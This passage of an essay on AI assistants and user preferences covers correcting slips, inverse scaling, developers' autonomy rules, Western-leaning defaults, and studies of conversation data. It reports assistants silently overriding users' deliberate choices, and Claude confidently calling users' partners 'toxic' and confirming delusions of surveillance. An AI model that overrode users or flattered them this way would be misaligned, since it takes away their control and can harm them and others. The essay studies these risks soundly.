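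People's choices correlated at 0.48 with the choices that maximised expected value. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the value-maximising choices but only 0.61 with what people actually chose. Without step-by-step reasoning, its predictions were less rational but no more accurate. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to what people chose.

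In a second experiment, the models saw choices between groups of sweets and judged how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. Someone who takes one red sweet over two others, for example, probably likes red sweets a lot. GPT-4o's ranking of the choices had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. Earlier psychological research had found that people also interpret others' choices as rational, although their own often aren't. The model therefore appears to have learned how people explain each other's behaviour, which differs from how they behave.

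This could lead an assistant to err in both directions. If it believes that people rarely slip, it will take too many slips at face value. For example, if it assumed a slip rate of 0.5% when the true rate is 3%, it would put the chance that a smoking-room request is sincere at 80% instead of 40%. But if it takes maximising expected value as the sign of a sensible choice, it may mistake a dislike of risk for an error, as when someone buys insurance that costs more than it is likely to return. Liu and colleagues tested what models predict and infer, not whether the models would overrule anyone.

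Later work is mixed on whether this has changed. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) had models play participants in experiments on business decisions. The models seemed more rational on average than the human participants, though they reproduced some human biases, such as overreacting to recent data when conditions were stable. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks that economists and psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. That study concerns the models' own answers, and a model that chooses as people do could still misjudge what a particular person meant.

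### Instructions that run against a strong expectation

The clearest early examples of models overriding explicit instructions come from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) reports eleven such tasks and four likely causes. One is that models tend to repeat memorised sequences instead of following the instructions in the prompt.

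Two of the tasks resemble handling an unusual request. In "resisting correction", the model must exactly copy a sentence that contains something odd, such as a misspelling, but it tends to produce the normal version. In "redefine", the model must use a new meaning for a familiar symbol. For instance, the prompt sets π to 462, and the model must give its first digit. The right answer is 4, but a model that relies on what it has memorised will answer 3.

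The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains why a larger model could do worse on tasks like these. If the wrong answer is the more likely text, a larger model can be more confident in it and so choose it more consistently. In the hotel example, too, a more accurate picture of typical guests wouldn't help the assistant recognise an unusual one.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance on six of the eleven tasks fell with model size, then rose again in still larger models. A single worked example in the prompt stopped the decline or eventually reversed it on all eleven. So models don't necessarily become more likely to override unusual requests as they improve. But someone had to write an example for each task, and ordinary users rarely give an assistant an example of taking them literally.

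These tests covered copying and definitions on models from several years ago, so they are weak evidence about how current assistants treat people's names, diets or money. Requests about those subjects are also harder to judge, because the instruction itself could be a mistake. The requests in this table are invented.

| Request | If it is a slip | If it is deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Address the card to "Jhon" | She meant "John" | That is how he spells his name |
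| A curry recipe with no onion or garlic | She forgot to finish the list | Her religion forbids both |
| Keep "I might could come" in the letter | She left in a word she meant to delete | It is how people talk where she lives |
| Name the database column "recieved_at" | She misspelled "received" | Older programs look for that spelling |
| Put my whole bonus toward my 2% mortgage | She meant the loan at 12% | She wants to own her home outright |

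Some of an assistant's departures from unusual requests would correct real mistakes, so counting departures wouldn't show how often the assistant was wrong to depart. A useful test would include both users who made a mistake and users who meant what they said, and it would record what each had wanted before the assistant replied. It would also report results separately for the second group, because the average across all users can improve even if everyone in that group gets worse results.

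### Correcting, objecting, asking and complying

An assistant that suspects a mistake can do the usual thing without telling the user, follow the request but object, ask before acting, or comply without comment. These options differ most in who bears the downsides.

In a hypothetical set of 100 requests for smoking rooms, 60 are mistakes and 40 are deliberate. A night in the wrong room is as bad as losing $100, and the effort of changing rooms in time is as bad as losing $10. Reading a note from the assistant is equivalent to losing $1, and answering a question is equivalent to losing $2. Of the answers, 3% are wrong.

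| Response | Cost to the 60 who slipped | Cost to the 40 who meant it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent correction | $0 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Silent compliance | $6,000 | $0 | $6,000 |
| Compliance with an objection | $660 | $40 | $700 |
| Correction with a note | $60 | $440 | $500 |
| Clarifying question | $300 | $200 | $500 |

I added a fifth row because much of the harm of correction comes from hiding it. Search engines often correct a query but show that they have done so and link to the original wording. In the example, a note about the correction reduces its cost from $4,000 to $500.

 

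Notes work only if people read them in time. If half the guests miss the note, complying while noting an objection costs about $3,350, and correcting the choice with a note costs about $2,250. If the hotel has no other rooms, the notes help no one. Asking avoids this problem because the assistant waits for an answer before acting, so it suits decisions that nobody can undo. But if getting the wrong room were only as bad as losing $1, asking would cost the guests more than either silent option.

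The totals also don't show how the costs build up for one person. Over 100 bookings, a guest who always wants a smoking room never gets one if the assistant silently corrects her, and she loses $10,000. With an assistant that silently complies, any guest makes about three mistakes over the same number of bookings and loses about $300.

An assistant that silently corrects requests also loses the evidence that could show its corrections are wrong. If it records each corrected request as a slip, it will underestimate how many people want smoking rooms and become more confident that the next request is a mistake. A guest who accepts the wrong booking because she is too tired to argue will seem to confirm that the correction was right. If the assistant asks her instead, it gets an answer it can remember for her next trip.

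### Slips, false beliefs and unwise choices

The case for intervening is strongest when the mistake is plainly a slip and the harm is permanent. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over if the car is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident. Even very unlikely slips can justify asking the user to confirm when enough is at stake. If one in 10,000 transfers goes to the wrong account, the expected loss on a $50,000 transfer is $5, which is more than the $2 it costs to answer.

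Other requests rest on false beliefs. Someone may ask to receive CPR if her heart stops because, like many people, she overestimates how often it works. Asking whether she is sure won't help, because she already feels sure. An assistant can tell her the survival rate and let her reconsider, leaving her to correct the error herself.

The harder cases involve a choice that the assistant considers unwise. Someone who puts her bonus toward a 2% mortgage may know that a savings account pays more and confirm the instruction whenever asked. Once she has confirmed it, the possibility of a slip is no longer a reason to resist. Overriding her would be *paternalism*, interfering with a person's choice for her own good.

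Defenders of such interference often say that they are helping people get what they really want. Behavioural economists have tried to work out what a person would choose with full information, unlimited attention and complete self-control, and to treat that as her true preference. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden call this purifying her preferences. They object that it assumes each person contains a rational agent whose consistent preferences would appear if her errors were removed. They see little reason in psychology to believe that such an agent exists.

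Suppose a diner chooses cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. She has no false beliefs about either and has made no logical error. An assistant that calls either choice the mistake has to decide what she ought to want, and it may well use what most people consider sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann's result leads to the same difficulty, since an assistant can't tell from her behaviour which choice is the error.

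This objection has much less force against correcting slips. A guest who left the "non" out of "non-smoking" would disown the request as soon as she saw it, so nobody needs a theory of her inner self to call it a mistake. An assistant can use her reaction to distinguish a slip from an unusual choice. If it shows her plainly what she is about to get and she still wants it, it has no good reason to keep treating the choice as a slip. It may still refuse for other reasons, such as harm to somebody else.

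### What developers' rules say about autonomy

The leading developers' published rules largely favour the user's own choices. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several, but someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content rewritten.

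Anthropic also wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix it the user's way. It should ask when a request is truly ambiguous, and avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants. If it won't do all of a task, it should say so instead of quietly doing a worse job.

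When a business builds a product on Claude, the constitution asks Claude to presume that the business's odd instructions are deliberate. If an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather, for example, Claude should assume there is a plausible reason, as a new employee would. The airline probably doesn't want to seem to be predicting delays. The more harmful an instruction could be, the less benefit of the doubt it gets. Users get slightly less latitude than businesses, and Anthropic says it is difficult to decide how much they should get.

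Claude should consider a user's long-term wellbeing as well as her immediate wishes, without being paternalistic, and shouldn't take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if asked. The constitution leaves the balance between these aims largely to Claude's judgment.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) wants its models to obey users and developers unless an instruction falls into specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer. It also warns about misunderstood tasks, such as when an assistant asked to clean up a desktop deletes the files on it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* lists respect for users' freedom as one of the framework's purposes.

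Both companies present these documents as aims. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Model Spec a "north star" and introduces tests of how well OpenAI's models follow it.

A rule that protects people's decisions applies only when an assistant recognises that someone has made one. An assistant that takes a guest's request for a smoking room to be a typing error can change it without seeing any conflict with the guest's autonomy. Anthropic's advice to ask about real ambiguity may not help, because a model that expects strongly enough that guests want non-smoking rooms won't find the request ambiguous.

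## Whose preferences count as typical, and the pressure to conform

More hotel guests probably want a smoking room in Jakarta than in San Francisco, so an assistant's estimate of what a typical guest wants depends on which guests it is based on. Every generic prior is an average over some population, but developers rarely choose that population directly. The population depends on who wrote the training text, who compared the responses, and what rules the developers added.

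### Where a model's defaults come from

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes an Anthropic model pretrained mostly on English text. The people who judged its responses were mainly North Americans, but Anthropic's written principles encouraged the model to consider perspectives from outside the United States.

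The researchers gave the model 2,556 multiple-choice questions from international surveys and compared its probability for each answer with the share of people in each country who chose it. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries, so the principles evidently did not cancel out the other influences.

Even the closest match could be poor. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it in the surveys.

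Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, made a similar comparison within the United States, using 1,498 poll questions and nine models. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, OpenAI's untuned model davinci scored 0.772 for very conservative Americans and 0.774 for liberals. The later text-davinci-003, tuned on human feedback, matched both groups less well, scoring 0.661 and 0.721, and the drop was larger for very conservative Americans. The two models may differ in other ways besides tuning, but across the study, tuned models leaned toward the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. All nine models represented widowed people, Mormons and people over 65 poorly.

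Tuning doesn't always have this effect. Durmus and colleagues found that the amount of human-feedback training hardly changed whose opinions their model resembled. Its leanings may have come mostly from pretraining, which also shapes the values in reward models.

Newer models still have Western defaults. According to *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models that answer as a "typical person" give answers close to those of Catholic European countries. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared three leading models' advice on personal dilemmas with local survey answers in ten countries. The advice was generally more individualist, and the gap in Nigeria was more than twice the average. In Japan the advice was less individualist, apparently because the models relied on an old stereotype of the country.

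### Everyday norms in 90 societies

The most detailed recent measurement concerns ordinary manners. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Respondents rated how appropriate behaviours such as singing or arguing are in situations such as a party or a restaurant, on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. The survey combined 15 behaviours with 10 situations to make 150 scenarios. Four language models then estimated each society's average rating for each scenario.

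| Model | Size of differences between societies (survey = 1) | Correlation across societies | Correlation across scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The last column shows that the models were fairly accurate about manners in general, such as which behaviour suits which setting. But they estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size, and were poor at identifying which societies are stricter about a given behaviour. Correcting for sampling noise raises the first column only to between 0.47 and 0.54. The models spread their ratings across scenarios more widely than people did, so their low estimates of the differences between societies weren't just a result of avoiding extreme numbers.

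When a model understates the differences between societies, it does the most harm to people whose preferences are far from the average. For example, if the worldwide average rating for eating on a bus is +0.8 and a model halves every society's distance from that average, its estimates are least accurate for the societies furthest from +0.8.

| Invented society | Actual rating | Model's estimate | Error |
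|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.6 | +0.7 | 0.1 |
| B | +0.2 | +0.5 | 0.3 |
| C | −0.6 | +0.1 | 0.7 |

The error is always half the society's distance from the average. In A and B, the model still gives the right advice. In C, it tells a visitor that she can eat lunch on the bus, although most people there would disapprove. In the real data, too, the models made larger errors for societies with unusual norms.

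Doubling every estimated difference would make the real models worse, even though it would fix this example. The formula used earlier for digital twins gives the squared error as 1 + s² − 2rs, where 1 is the error from assuming that every society has the average norm, s is the size of the estimated differences, and r is the correlation across societies. If the models' averages are right, the values in the table give errors of roughly 0.91 to 1.00, hardly better than ignoring culture. Scaling the estimated differences up to full size would raise the errors to between 1.34 and 1.54. Larger estimates would help only if the models were better at predicting which societies differ.

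Language models capture cultural differences in some behaviours better than in others. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this is because people write more explicitly about cultural differences in behaviour they consider vulgar. This explanation is tentative because the study covered only 15 behaviours.

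The models were also more accurate for more developed societies. However, these societies tended to have more typical norms and to distinguish more sharply between scenarios, and most of the advantage disappeared after the researchers adjusted for both.

Using the local language helped a little. In a test on 16 societies, it made up 22% to 69% of the shortfall in variation, depending on the model, but the extra variation was not consistently accurate. Algeria and Saudi Arabia had used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the difference between their norms in either English or Arabic.

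When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. But Americans' actual ratings ranked only between 4th and 24th closest of the 90. The default ratings therefore reflect the models' estimates for Americans better than they reflect Americans' actual ratings.

Norms also change over time, and most of the models didn't track this well. Eriksson and colleagues compared norms in 26 of the societies with those in a survey from about twenty years earlier. Guessing that every norm had loosened would have been right for 56% of scenarios. Gemini was right for 65%, and the other models for 46% to 52%.

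The survey used convenience samples, and about 70% of participants were students. This probably doesn't explain the weak correlations, because asking GPT-5 about students specifically barely improved them. The survey's answers about broader values also agreed fairly well with nationally representative data.

### What suggestions do to writing and opinions

A skewed default can also change what users write. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote short texts on subjects such as their favourite food and festival. About half, chosen at random, saw autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. The researchers did not ask for Western suggestions, but the most common ones included "is pizza because" and "is christmas because".

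Suggestions supplied 53% of the text in the Indian participants' essays and 42% in the Americans'. The researchers concluded that the suggestions made the writing more Western. They also report that Indians had to modify suggestions in more of their tasks (63.5% against 59.4%), but that gap is smaller than the uncertainty in the two figures and could easily be due to chance. Both groups finished about a third faster with suggestions, so a user may accept some loss of character in her writing to save time.

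An earlier experiment tested whether suggestions can change opinions too. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. The control group wrote alone, and the others used a GPT-3-based assistant that the researchers had instructed to argue for one side. Those participants were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for their assistant's side.

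In a survey afterwards, 45% of participants with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the opposite direction. Both effects were small, at about 0.2 standard deviations. Haste explains only part of the change in the posts, since people who spent four to six minutes writing were also affected. Most participants considered the suggestions balanced and reasonable.

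The researchers deliberately made the bias strong and inserted extra instructions to maintain it when a participant disagreed. Their result shows the effect an opinionated assistant can have, and an ordinary assistant's milder leanings would probably affect each person less. But an ordinary assistant may nudge millions of people in the same direction, whereas the experiment's two assistants pushed in opposite directions.

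### Handing over judgments

Some users ask directly for an assistant's judgment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace her value judgments, or lead her to act against her values. They call this risk *disempowerment potential* because a transcript rarely shows what someone values or does afterwards.

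Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of handing over value judgments or actions were less common, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software.

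People who left value judgments to Claude typically asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner's behaviour was acceptable. Claude often gave a confident verdict, and users seldom pushed back. The researchers found no case in which a user later recognised that a verdict had gone against their own values. They did find users who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Regret shows up only if someone returns to the same conversation and mentions it, so the researchers probably undercounted these cases.

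Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) counted a much wider range of behaviour in *LLMs as Oracles*. They define *oracle use* as asking a model to interpret or judge a personal situation, make a decision or decide what to write. Asking for several possible approaches, or for edits to one's own draft, doesn't count. In 140,834 messages donated by 52 people, the share of oracle requests rose steadily between late 2022 and August 2026. Participants tended to underestimate how often they made such requests, and 23 of the 52 said they used AI more than they wanted to.

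The definition includes asking for a plan for the evening or a text to cancel a meeting. Most people would call these ordinary errands, so the trend doesn't show that people are giving up their values. The donors were also a small group who already used AI for personal matters. A separate experiment offers firmer evidence that people defer more to machines. Cheng and colleagues had 520 people discuss a personal decision with either an AI system or what they believed was another person. A language model played both parts. Oracle requests made up 20% of messages to the AI system and 11% of those to the supposed human.

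Handing a judgment to an AI assistant may reinforce a person's existing view instead of pulling her toward the average. In Sharma and colleagues' data, Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by agreeing too readily with what they already thought. A user who asks an open question may get the model's default view, but if she makes her own view clear, the model may repeat it with more confidence.

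### In defence of typical defaults

Typical defaults serve most people well on most everyday matters. Eriksson and colleagues found high correlations across scenarios, which means a model can usually distinguish acceptable from unacceptable behaviour even in a society it has little information about. They also cite earlier research in which language models estimated American norms more accurately than most Americans did.

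Shared norms also protect people who aren't part of the conversation. Suppose a man asks for help with a message telling his sister that she can't bring her children to their father's funeral. An assistant that relies only on his preferences will make the message as firm as he likes, but one that also draws on how people usually feel about funerals may suggest that he ask her first. The assistant has no information from the sister, so typical preferences are its best evidence of what she wants.

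The danger is greatest when a user asks for a judgment of someone else. Sharma and colleagues describe conversations in which Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's side, and users ended relationships partly on that basis. Claude would not have learned anything about the partner by learning more about the user.

Personalization can also entrench a person's views. Santurkar and colleagues warn that models which can adopt any group's opinions might worsen polarization and create echo chambers. They add that matching a group's views more closely isn't always desirable, since some of those views may be racist. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues considered most worrying, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that they were under surveillance or had a divine mission, and these beliefs usually became more elaborate as the conversation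 went on. An assistant that had a perfect model of such a user and deferred to it would make her more isolated.

These objections suggest that assistants should limit personalization, not avoid it. An assistant can reasonably follow a person's own tastes in what she eats, how she travels and how her letters sound. It has less reason to follow them in how it treats other people, and none in what it presents as fact. Many requests fall between these categories, including the message about the funeral, which is his to write but concerns his sister's loss.

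### Changing the default

The simplest remedy is to offer several options. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that asking a model for responses with varied values makes it much more likely that at least one reflects traditional values. Cheng and colleagues tried another remedy, training models to support users' own reasoning rather than give a verdict. When 200 people compared the resulting answers with the original ones, they preferred the original answers for immediate use but chose the less directive answers as better for helping them develop their own interpretation. Developers who train on immediate preferences could therefore undo this remedy without meaning to.

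Settings that users control can also change a model's behaviour. Cheng and colleagues added a short description of the user's goal to each prompt. Models gave fewer verdicts when it described someone who wanted to work the matter out for herself, and more when it described someone who wanted a quick answer. When the models had to guess the goal, three leading commercial ones assumed about half the time that the user wanted a quick answer. Yet only 6 of the 52 data donors leaned toward being told what to do, while 24 wanted an equal balance of the two and 22 wanted help reaching their own conclusions. The donors had not written those prompts, but the difference is a good reason to ask users instead of guessing. A setting does nothing for people who never change it, so developers still have to choose a sensible default.

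Group-level models replace the general average with the average for a country or other group. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which naming a country brought models' answers closer to those of survey respondents there for 71% to 81% of countries, depending on the model. The models still leaned Western, and naming the country didn't help for roughly a quarter of countries.

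A country label can also produce a caricature. When Durmus and colleagues asked a model how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74%. About 31% of Russians had chosen that answer, roughly the same share as Americans. *Calibrated Value Personas* proposes building simulated populations from the range of answers that real people in a country gave, instead of the model's associations with the country's name.

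More specific group labels may add little. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) cites a study in which models gave nearly the same spread of answers whichever social group they were told to represent. Even an accurate group average can be wrong for the person asking. A woman in Lagos who wants to marry against her family's wishes might get more useful advice from a model that defaults to individualist values than from one that has learned the average Nigerian view.

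Only information about the individual can correct that error. In the interview study described earlier, such information reduced most of the gaps in accuracy between social groups. This is the best evidence that it helps people whom the generic prior fits badly. The evidence that individual adaptation makes assistants more useful is weaker, since participants in *PRISM-X* barely preferred an individually adapted model to one tuned on everyone's judgements.

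A little information about the user may be enough for some tasks. In the autocomplete study, GPT-4o offered Western suggestions by default but switched to Indian ones once the writer mentioned something Indian. A suggestion appeared about 0.6 seconds after the writer stopped typing, so a participant who hesitated after "My favourite food is" could see "pizza" before she had typed anything that would change the suggestion.
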